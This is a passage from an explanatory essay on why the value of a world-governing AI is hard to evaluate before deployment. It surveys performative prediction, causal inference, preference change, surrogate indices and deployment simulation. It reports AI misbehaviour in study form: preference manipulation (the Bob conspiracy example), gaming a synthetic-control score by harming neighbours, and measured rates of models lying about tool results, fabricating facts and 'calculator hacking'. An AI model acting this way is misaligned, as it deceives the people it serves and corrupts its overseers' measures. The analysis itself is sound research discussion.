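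Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same mathematics could describe a bank that forecasts whether borrowers will repay. Let X be +1 for a borrower with a good record and −1 for one with a poor record, and let Y be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The bank's forecast is 1/2 + θX, and the true probability of repayment is

P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how much the borrower's record matters by itself, and ε measures how strongly repayment reacts to the forecast. If ε is positive, forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because a favourable forecast earns a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay. If ε is negative, they are partly self-defeating, perhaps because borrowers with favourable forecasts take on too much debt. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and Y.

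Take μ = 0.2. At first the bank forecasts 50 percent for everyone, so θ = 0. Borrowers with good records then repay 70 percent of the time and those with poor records 30 percent. These rates are the same for every value of ε, because the formula multiplies ε by zero. An analyst who fits a model to this data will choose θ = 0.2, which means forecasting 70 and 30 percent. On the same data this model has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Then the bank deploys it:

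| Reaction to forecasts | Good-record borrowers who repay | Loss in the test | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 74% | 0.21 | 0.194 |
| ε = 0 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ε = −0.2 | 66% | 0.21 | 0.226 |

The top and bottom rows are a small version of worlds A and B. The analyst's estimate is wrong by 0.016 in both, which is half the difference between their realised losses. No number of further loans at θ = 0 would improve the estimate.

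The analyst could still justify a margin of error by assuming a limit on the reaction. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε-sensitive* if changing θ by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure the movement of the data by "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. It follows that

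error of the test ≤ L × ε × (distance from θ₀ to θ),

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the bank, L is 0.4, so with ε = 0.2 and a distance of 0.2 the limit is 0.016, which matches the table. If the analyst knew that ε was no larger than 0.05 in either direction, the limit would fall to 0.004.

So an evaluator who knows the limit on the world's reaction can work out the error, but data from θ₀ contain no information about that limit. A bank might get it from earlier changes to its forecasts, or from other banks, but no AI has governed the world before, so there are no earlier policy changes to learn from. The formula also agrees with the earlier finding about familiar policies, because the error shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one.

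### Retraining after deployment

In practice, a bank whose forecasts were wrong would retrain its model on the new data. Suppose ε = 0.2. After the first deployment, 74 percent of good-record borrowers repay, so the bank raises θ to 0.24. Repayment rises again, and the next values of θ are 0.248 and 0.2496. They approach 0.25, where the bank forecasts 75 percent repayment and 75 percent repay. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces.

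A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model judged on its own data. For the bank the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε):

| Choice when ε = 0.2 | θ | Forecast for good records | Actual repayment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

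The optimal model exaggerates, but it still has the lowest loss because its exaggeration pushes repayment rates further from 50 percent, and more extreme rates are easier to predict. Among borrowers with poor records, 23 percent repay instead of 25 percent. The model is optimal only for the chosen loss, and a bank that cared about its borrowers would need a different loss.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

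ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, β and γ are both 2, so when ε is 0.2, each round removes 80 percent of the remaining distance.

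If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A road might behave this way if drivers fill it when an app forecasts light traffic and avoid it when the app forecasts a jam. Retraining would then switch between the two forecasts forever. Governments create similar jumps whenever they use a cut-off. For example, Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold.

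Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be bad. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this distance can be too large to guarantee that a stable model is good. The paper gives an example in which the only stable model is also the worst one. The example is purely mathematical, but it could describe a bus network.

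Suppose a city can set its bus service at any level θ from 0 to 10. People choose where to live partly based on the service, so the number who live near a route settles at z = 0.75θ. The network's benefit is θ × z and its cost is θ²/2. At full service (θ = 10), z is 7.5 and the net benefit is 75 − 50 = 25, the highest the city can get.

An analyst who takes z = 7.5 as given will calculate that cutting the service to 7.5 would raise the net benefit to 28.1. The city makes the cut, people move away until z is 5.6, and the net benefit is 14.1. The analyst then uses the new data to recommend a cut to 5.6 and forecasts a net benefit of 15.8, but the city gets 7.9. If the city keeps repeating this process, it ends up with no buses and a net benefit of zero. That outcome is stable because adding a bus only costs money when nobody lives near the route.

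In this example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so it meets the condition for convergence. Miller and colleagues show that the problem can arise whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and cannot tell whether those ideas make sense outside it. The city's analyst has the same difficulty, because each cut looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data, and by the end no data remain from a city with good buses.

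To avoid this, an evaluator has to anticipate the reaction. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map, then choosing the model that the estimate predicts will do best. Doing that for a governing AI before deployment would solve most of the evaluation problem, if someone could do it. But estimating the map requires data from more than one deployed model and an assumption about the map's shape. Miller and colleagues develop the method for cases where the deployed model shifts the data by an amount proportional to θ.

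Retraining also requires deployment, because each round needs data produced under the previous round's model. A bank could start with a small change. At θ = 0.02, for example, repayment among good-record borrowers would be 70.4 percent if ε is 0.2 and 69.6 percent if it is −0.2. The difference is a tenth of what it was at θ = 0.2, so the bank would need about a hundred times as many loans to detect it equally reliably. To predict the effect of a larger change, it would also have to assume that borrowers' reactions are proportional to the size of the change.

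### Policies that change their own environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the theory from separate predictions to sequences of decisions. In its model, the reward for each action and the transition probabilities (how likely each situation is to follow from an action) both depend on the deployed policy π. A test in today's environment measures the value of π in the environment that the current policy created, but what matters is its value in the environment that π itself creates.

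Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. It could describe a tax office that either audits a return or accepts it as filed. If the office audits a share θ of returns, auditing a return is worth 1/2 − εθ and accepting one is worth 1/2 + εθ. People cheat less when audits are common, so each audit recovers less money and each accepted return loses less.

Let ε be 0.2. If the office never audits, both actions are worth 0.5, so the data give no reason to change the policy, and it is stable. If the office audits a quarter of returns, an audit is worth 0.45 and an acceptance 0.55, for an average of 0.525. This policy is better but not stable, because an analyst who compared 0.45 with 0.55 would recommend ending audits. Once people noticed the change, the average would fall back to 0.5.

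Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds only mildly to policy changes and the designers add a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The guarantee is very conservative. With five situations, a discount factor of 0.95 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the required penalty weight is about 5.8 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that large would leave them with almost no influence on the policy. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem gives no way to tell when.

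They also point out that the learner's data on each new environment comes only from the policy it has just deployed. After every round, estimating how any other policy would do is an off-policy problem, as it was with old records, so their analysis with limited data needs an assumption about coverage.

For several years, work on performative reinforcement learning aimed only at stable policies. One paper let the environment adjust gradually to a new policy, which matters for any handover in stages. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first algorithm proven to approach the optimal policy in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the desired precision. In each round, the algorithm makes many pairs of tiny, opposite changes to the current policy. It evaluates each changed policy in the environment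 that policy would create, uses the differences to estimate which direction improves the policy, and takes a small step that way.

Chen and Huang tested the new algorithm on a simulated problem with five situations and four actions. The reward for an action was the probability with which the policy chose it, so the environment rewarded consistency. A policy that chose at random earned an average of 1/4 per step, while one that always took the same action in a given situation would earn 1. Retraining started from the random policy and stayed there, because under that policy all four actions had the same reward. The new algorithm found much better policies.

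This shows that learning can achieve more than stability, at least in a small problem, but it took 802,000 evaluations (2,000 in each of 401 rounds). A computer could calculate each one because the researchers had specified how the environment would react. Without that knowledge, each evaluation would require a deployment, and at one day each they would take about 2,200 years. Under the theorem, making the result ten times as precise could take roughly 10,000 times as many evaluations.

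The theorem also requires the environment to react smoothly and every situation to recur often enough under every policy, which rules out irreversible change. Finally, a penalty must outweigh the environment's reaction. The penalty here keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. The test problem falls far short of this last condition, since the penalty contributes at most 2 in the paper's formula while the reaction subtracts at least 80,000. The algorithm can evidently work where nobody has proved that it will, but that is not enough for an evaluator who needs a guarantee.

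### Accurate forecasts from repeated trials

Morgenstern's conclusion was still too pessimistic. In the setting Perdomo studies, a forecaster can always find forecasts that are accurate even though they change the outcome, about as efficiently as when forecasts have no effect. The outcome does not have to respond smoothly to the forecast, so the method covers cases like the road and the traffic app.

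The standard of accuracy, called *multicalibration*, requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups chosen in advance. For example, if a clinic predicts a 30 percent risk of heart disease for some patients, about 30 percent of them should develop it, and the same should hold separately for the smokers and the people over 60 among them.

The forecaster learns by publishing a forecast and observing the outcome, over n rounds. One algorithm that Perdomo uses records past errors and gives more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It then picks the next forecast so that the weighted errors cancel out. After n rounds the forecaster has n forecasting rules and chooses one at random for each new case.

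The guarantee depends on the number of rounds, n. With 100 checks and 95 percent confidence, a million rounds limit the error on every check to about 0.02. With a single round, the same formula gives a limit of 21, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1.

Each round must also bring a new case from the same population, and people must react to forecasts in the same way as before. A forecast about one person may change that person's outcome, but not other people's outcomes or the characteristics of the people who come next. Outcomes must lie within a fixed range. A health service that makes forecasts for thousands of similar patients might come close to these conditions, and so might some routine parts of a governing AI's work. But the AI's policy as a whole would get only one round, and its second decade would begin in a world shaped by its first.

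Accurate forecasts may also be of little use. Perdomo gives an example that could describe currencies with fixed exchange rates, where traders react to forecasts about whether each rate will hold. The true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and just above 50 percent will be right on average, since the rates hold about half the time.

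These forecasts pass every reasonable check and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their squared loss is about 0.25, the same as for guesses about a fair coin. If the forecaster instead always announced 0 percent, only 1 percent of the rates would hold, and if the forecaster always announced 100 percent, 99 percent would. Either way the loss would be 0.01. The two announcements are equally accurate, although one of them brings down nearly every currency, so someone has to decide which outcome is better before choosing between them. (Market forecasts can move outcomes too, so the same question arises for them.)

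### Can anyone model the response in advance?

All of these methods learn the world's reaction by causing it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the reaction to a new and capable system operating at scale cannot be learned any other way. They call AI development "solipsistic" when it treats the world as a source of data that does not respond to the system. Their *train-test-deploy gap* is the systematic difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded to it.

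The paper describes three kinds of response to a policy: people change their habits, organisations change their rules, and other AI systems retrain. In one example, hospitals adopt an AI that reads scans. Junior radiologists train on scans that the AI has already marked, so they learn to read scans as it does. Senior radiologists lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. The AI then learns from its own readings after radiologists confirm them. A test on old scans would reveal none of this, and the result resembles the gradual loss of skills in world B.

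Trivedi and colleagues expect the gap to grow with capability. Other people have little reason to adapt to a weak system, but a strong reason to break a pattern that a system exploits aggressively. They conclude that the results of running such a system among people who know it exists are "unobservable by construction".

The paper argues that novelty, reflexivity and the number of actors are obstacles to predicting how people will adapt to a governing AI. It is responding to the objection that this adaptation is just harder to predict, since economists already estimate how people will respond to a new tax before it takes effect, and a developer could try to do the same for a governing AI.

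Reflexivity is the problem that a forecast becomes part of what people respond to. This alone does not rule out accurate prediction, as the 1954 proofs show, and a forecaster can learn to predict well with enough repeated trials. The problem is much more serious when nobody has yet seen how people react to the forecast.

With so many actors, there is good reason not to model every person, institution and algorithm at once, but an evaluator may not need to. In the bank example, the single number ε summarises how all the borrowers react. Trivedi and colleagues object that people usually make such problems manageable by treating the other actors as fixed, which repeats the original error. A summary like ε avoids that error as long as it stays the same under the new policy, but Lucas raised the question of whether it would.

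Novelty is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Past data can inform expectations about how individuals behave, but they don't include the effect of the AI's own presence. Data from before any new policy have the same gap, yet planners can still make useful forecasts about a city's first congestion charge from other cities' charges. As with the bridge, these forecasts depend on similar cases, which a governing AI lacks. Trivedi and colleagues also accept that responses are "predictable in kind" even when the details are uncertain. For example, a developer could be fairly sure that people would look for loopholes in the AI's rules without knowing how many they would find or how much damage would result. Such forecasts are useful, but they don't come with a justified margin of error.

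The paper also argues from legitimacy that people in an open society need to be able to challenge decisions and demand reasons, even if an AI could predict every response to its rule. This argument concerns whether anyone should give an AI such authority, which is a separate question from whether its value can be estimated. But legitimacy also has practical effects, because people who stop accepting an arrangement may resist it, work around it or withdraw from it. An evaluator of a governing AI would therefore also have to forecast whether people will accept its rule.

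Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a single AI system has to act among people, institutions and other algorithms, and that designing it as if they would not respond only delays the problem until deployment. They are replying to the claim that one well-aligned system is easier to make safe than many. Their reply also applies to a similar argument that a defender of a single governing AI might make, that it would face fewer of these interactions because it would have no rivals of equal power.

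Trivedi and colleagues propose *dynamic evaluation*, in which test partners change their strategies in response to what the system does. This would improve on a fixed test, because developers would find out early if a system did well only against people who never adapted. The test partners would still have to adapt as real people and institutions would, and Trivedi and colleagues say that calibration against deployment is vital to getting this right. The developers of the first governing AI would have no earlier deployment to calibrate against.

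## What would count as the right answer?

Suppose evaluators have a complete record of the world for a century after the governing AI starts governing, including every harvest, war and opinion poll. To rule out luck, they also have records of many other runs of the same century under the same policy. They would then know the distribution map, because they could look at the data that the policy produces. They still couldn't tell whether people were right to deploy the AI, because they would have nothing to compare these records with and no agreed way to score them. Real evaluators would also have to wait a century for even one record, and judge by early signs in the meantime.

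### The missing comparison

Suppose life expectancy rises from 73 years to 85 under the AI. If human governments would have raised it to 80, the AI added five years, but if they would have raised it to 90, life expectancy is five years lower because of the AI. The record of the AI's rule would be the same in both cases.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He wrote Y_t(u) for the outcome that a unit u (a person, a field, a country) would have under a treatment, and Y_c(u) for the outcome that the same unit would have under the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

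Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe both terms of the comparison. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the standard one. The missing term is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under a different policy. For a governing AI, the whole world takes the place of the child, and the alternative policy is whatever people would have done without the AI.

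Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible and described two ways around the problem, both of which need assumptions that nobody can test directly. His "scientific solution" treats different times, or different units, as interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a moment before. To use this method on the world, people could live under the AI for fifty years, then dismiss it and govern themselves for the next fifty. The comparison would be fair only if both periods offered the same opportunities and the AI's rule had no lasting effects. A laboratory can avoid that difficulty by testing two nearly identical girders, but doing the same here would require a second Earth.

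The "statistical solution" estimates the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one. For example, researchers give a drug to a random subset of thousands of patients and compare their average outcome with that of the rest. Holland warns that when effects vary widely, the average can be irrelevant to a particular unit, so even a trial on a thousand inhabited planets might not show how the policy would affect ours.

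Economists often face a milder version of the problem when one region adopts a policy and no other region is quite like it. They use *synthetic control*, a method Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced in 2003. As *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) explains, researchers find a weighted average of comparable regions without the policy, called the "donor pool", that matches the treated region's history before the policy. They then use that average as the counterfactual.

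Suppose region R hands its water system to an AI. In the three years before, R had 10, 12 and 14 days of shortage, region P had 8, 10 and 12, and region Q had 12, 14 and 16. The average of P and Q, called the synthetic R, matches R's history exactly. In the year after the handover, P has 13 days, Q has 17 and R has 9. The synthetic R has 15, so the AI seems to have prevented six days of shortage.

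That conclusion depends on the AI having no effect on P or Q. Suppose it achieved part of its result by ending water sales to P, which then had 17 days of shortage instead of 13. The synthetic R would then have 17 days, and the AI would seem to have prevented eight, so harming a neighbour would have improved its score.

*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) shows how to find and exclude donors affected by the policy, provided that past patterns would have continued without it. The method in *A robust regression approach* works even when some donors are affected and we don't know which, as long as more than half of the pool is unaffected, but a world-governing AI would affect every donor.

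The AI's designers could leave a few countries outside its authority, but those countries would still trade with the governed ones, copy their technology and lose emigrants to them. They would probably also be unusual. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) notes that a mix of very dissimilar regions can give quite biased results when later outcomes do not depend linearly on earlier ones. The excluded countries might be informative for the first few years, before the AI's influence reached them, but they would be a poor stand-in for a century of the whole world without it.

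### A policy that changes its judges

Even if the evaluators also had the missing world, and so had two complete histories to compare, they would still need U, the function that scores them. They could ask people which history is better, but a century of AI rule would affect what people want, and nearly everyone alive at the end would have grown up under it. Trivedi and colleagues allow for this in their account of deployment, in which other people's responses can change the measure of reward as well as how the world develops.

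*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score everything that happens. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. In one example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's original preferences value each exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each one at +100.

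The same numbers could describe an AI that replaces elected local councils with its own decisions. People who are used to councils value each decade without them at −100. After the first decade people have adapted, and they value each further decade at +100. Suppose that keeping the councils is worth 0 by anyone's preferences. The scores over ten decades are then:

| Preferences used for scoring | Replace the councils | Keep the councils |
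|---|---|---|
| Those at deployment, for all ten decades | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those of each decade, for that decade | +800 | 0 |
| Those at the end, for all ten decades | +1,000 | 0 |

The evaluators know every fact about this history and still cannot tell whether the policy was good. Many readers will side with the top row because the AI manufactured the later approval. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can reverse that intuition. Suppose the AI abolishes child marriage in a society where most adults support the practice, and their grandchildren are glad that it did. Now the bottom row looks more trustworthy.

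Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing whose preferences count, and find a serious weakness in each. Using *present preferences* risks locking them in. An AI that served the preferences of slaveholders in 1800 might have spent the next century protecting slavery. This standard can also make people miserable. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would come to hate the life. An AI that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would rate every later step at −10.

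Using *later preferences* rewards an AI for producing people who are easy to please. Scoring each period by the preferences of the people living in it gives some weight to the original objectors in the table, but that weight shrinks as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second. If people would give higher average scores after the change than they could ever give without it, changing their preferences becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon. Replacing the councils becomes the better policy by the third decade, and a governing AI would have about the longest horizon possible.

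Evaluators might look for *stable preferences*, which people would keep once they had them. In this example both sets are stable, because people who have councils want to keep them and people who have adapted to life without them don't want them back. The city that ended up with no buses was stable too. Evaluators could instead use the preferences that people would have developed without the AI. This avoids freezing today's opinions and gives no credit for approval the AI manufactured. But it rules out letting the AI help people reach better values than they would have reached alone, and it requires data from a world without the AI, which evaluators don't have.

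That leaves *idealised preferences*, or what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". The standard is attractive in principle because it need not favour any generation, but nobody can observe what idealised people would want. Someone would have to decide how much extra knowledge to give them and what kind of reflection counts, and different decisions could give the same policy different scores.

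Evaluators could also combine several standards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. If the people at deployment get weight q and the people at the end get the rest, the score for replacing the councils is −1,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is positive only if q is below one half. The verdict depends on q, which evaluators cannot determine by observation.

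Later work has strengthened the case against a fixed snapshot. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People's values move towards those of their neighbours and towards whatever suits current conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards its picture of what they valued before. If conditions drift steadily and everyone is alike, it follows from the model's equations that people's values lag behind conditions by

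(1 + α/λ)/w steps,

where w is how fast people learn from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its picture. With w = 0.1, the lag is 10 steps without the assistant. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, it is 50. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend AI systems that adapt as values change.

This is good evidence that an AI loyal to old preferences could do harm, but evaluators can't use it to decide which new preferences to trust. The researchers built into the model a point in "value space" that represents the best values for current conditions. That point moves independently of the AI, but a governing AI would help create the conditions to which people's values adapt. Tomašev and colleagues also say that they are making no ethical prescription, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

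Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest judging how preferences form instead of picking a date. They ask whether the changes are coherent, whether people have good information and endorse the changes on reflection, and whether there are limits on manipulation. Evaluators would check whether people gave up the councils after an open debate or after the AI had removed the councils from the school curriculum. A complete record would contain evidence about that, so this standard makes better use of the record than the others do.

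It would still leave room for dispute. Kanwal and Tran accept that societies shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and public health campaigns for example, so someone has to decide where teaching ends and manipulation begins. Endorsement also depends on when people are asked, and Bob the conspiracy theorist may sincerely endorse what happened to him. The wording of the question can change the answer too. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate.

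Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose goals are changing, even though they have no theory of whose preferences count, and an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. That could be good enough for an assistant, but it would not give evaluators of a governing AI an agreed score to measure its errors against.

### Judging before the results are in

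People would have to agree on a measure before anyone could bet on it. Suppose they chose average income in the AI's hundredth year. They would still have to decide in year five whether to keep the AI. Economists have a method for predicting long-run effects from early ones.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of data. Suppose a city wants to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates years later. Records of former pupils show how test scores predict graduation, and a short experiment shows how smaller classes affect test scores. In the records, say, each extra point in maths predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. If smaller classes add 4 points in maths and 2 in reading, the predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The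 *surrogate index* is each pupil's predicted long-run outcome, based on the early measurements.

They tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had assigned 4,405 people to the programme at random and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term Riverside results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters (three-month periods), using records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early outcomes to later ones. For comparison, they also took the early effect on employment at face value:

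| Quarters of data | Early effect at face value | Surrogate index | Nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

With eighteen months of data, the index came within 0.3 points of a result that took nine years to collect. The face-value estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. (According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the technology industry uses such estimates too, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, and calls them "autosurrogates".)

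The first row matters more for a governing AI. After one quarter, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, but it was wrong by 5.3. The standard error reflects chance variation in the samples, not the possibility that a single quarter's data misses most of what matters. The researchers could tell that one quarter was too few and six were enough because they had the nine-year results to check against.

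Companies can check in the same way. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the method to 200 Netflix experiments. Its findings on statistical significance matched the long-term ones, measured at two months, about 95 percent of the time. Agreement was easier because most of the experiments showed no significant effect. If Netflix had relied on the index, 79 percent of the changes it approved would also have passed the long-term test, and it would have approved 65 percent of all the changes that passed.

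The method relies on three assumptions, and a world-changing policy puts all of them in doubt. One is *unconfoundedness*, which means there are no hidden confounders. Random assignment guaranteed this in Riverside, but a single governed world has no control group.

*Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes that researchers have measured. World B's gradual loss of skills might not yet have affected incomes or health in year five. Trivedi and colleagues add that an AI can change its policy within days, while skills, laws and norms may take years to adjust, so the early figures would come from a society that had barely begun to adapt. A policy can also raise an indicator directly, as in Athey and colleagues' example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. *Nonparametric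 Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which users become more engaged in the short term but more of them eventually leave.

*Comparability* means that early outcomes predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests being more wary when the early results of a training scheme come from Guatemala but the records linking early to late employment come from Mexico. For a governing AI, the records linking early to late outcomes would come from human governments. Five years of fast growth may be a much weaker sign of later success under an AI that voters cannot remove than under a government that they can.

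More early measurements make surrogacy more plausible, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to deal with hidden confounders. But Athey and colleagues prove that evaluators cannot test the three assumptions with the two sets of data. They also show that without surrogacy, if the long-run outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. If evaluators assume that the part of the effect that bypasses the early measurements is at most c, the bias is also at most c, but they cannot confirm that limit from the data.

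Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of many past programmes that records which early measurements predicted their long-run results. A similar library for governing AIs would need records from several that had already completed their terms.

### Outcomes that nearly everyone rejects

A critic could object that this exaggerates how much people disagree. People may argue about local councils, but hardly anyone, in this generation or the next, would want extinction, famine or the mass imprisonment of innocent people, so evaluators could recognise a disaster without settling the rest of U.

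The objection is right, and Carroll and colleagues offer a way to make it precise. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences that people might come to hold. Replacing the councils fails this test because the people at deployment object. The test is so cautious that in many cases only doing nothing would pass, but the reverse test is useful. A history is unambiguously bad if it is worse than carrying on without the AI by every plausible standard. A short list of such histories would be a partial *ground truth*, an independently established right answer for some cases.

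It can rank policies as well as histories. Suppose a catastrophe scores −1,000 by every standard and every other history scores between 0 and 100, with no agreement about where. Policy P has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and policy Q has a 15 percent chance. The value of P is at least 0.05 × −1,000 = −50. The value of Q is at most 0.15 × −1,000 + 0.85 × 100 = −65. P is therefore better by every standard, even if the argument about councils is never settled.

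If the chances are 1 percent and 2 percent, this reasoning fails. P could be worth as little as −10 and Q as much as 78, so Q may rank higher under some standards. A partial ground truth is therefore enough to reject a reckless policy, but not to choose between two fairly safe ones or to weigh one catastrophe against another, as when a policy would risk a famine to prevent a war.

People would have to write the list before deployment, since an AI that could persuade them to accept losing their councils might also persuade them to accept mass imprisonment. They would still be relying on present preferences, but only for a few outcomes, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a later generation to want famine back. People would also have to agree on thresholds, such as how many prisoners count as mass imprisonment.

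The missing comparison is still a problem, because a famine that happens under the AI might have been worse without the AI. Delay is less of a problem for bad outcomes than for good ones, because a famine in the third year is already a result, while three years without a famine could be the start of either world A or world B.

The probabilities of 5 and 15 percent were also assumed. With an agreed list of catastrophes, evaluators would know how to score a history that contained one, but they would still have to find out how often the policy leads to a catastrophe.

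## Could a simulation stand in for the world?

Developers could estimate how often a policy leads to catastrophe by putting the AI in charge of an artificial world, running that world thousands of times and counting the disasters. They could do this before deployment without harming anyone. But the estimate would be only as good as the artificial world, so they would need a reason to trust that world.

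### How a simulation earns trust

Suppose a carmaker uses a computer model of a new car to predict that the front will crumple by 40 centimetres if the car hits a wall at 50 kilometres an hour. Its engineers then drive a real car into a wall and measure 46 centimetres. They look for the cause, perhaps a joint that is too stiff in the model, and correct it. After enough rounds of this, they can rely on the model for crashes they have never staged, such as one at 52 kilometres an hour. Weather forecasters can check their models more easily, because every day they can compare the weather with the previous day's forecast.

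Developers of a governing AI could build a model of the world and use it to predict what would happen with the AI in charge. They could also correct the model if they knew where it was wrong. But before deployment, they have no outcome to compare the prediction with.

The developers could instead test the model on the past, by starting it in 1950 with human governments in charge and seeing whether it produced something like the next seventy years. This could expose a bad model, but passing would only show that the model can reproduce life under human governments. Worlds A and B have the same history up to the day of deployment, so the test could not distinguish between them. The developers need to know what would happen under the AI policy, which is far outside the range of the historical data. *SocioVerse2* (2026) presents a framework for simulating societies over time and checks its results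 against records including census trends, official statistics and market data, but cautions that claims about real-world causal effects still require external validation.

### Replaying real conversations

For chatbots, developers can carry out every step, including the comparison. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation. Its researchers take recorded conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it finds is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI measures the same rate in real conversations and compares it with the forecast.

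In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while tests made from prompts that had caused trouble in the past did so in 7.

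The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were uneven. These are four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of software tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

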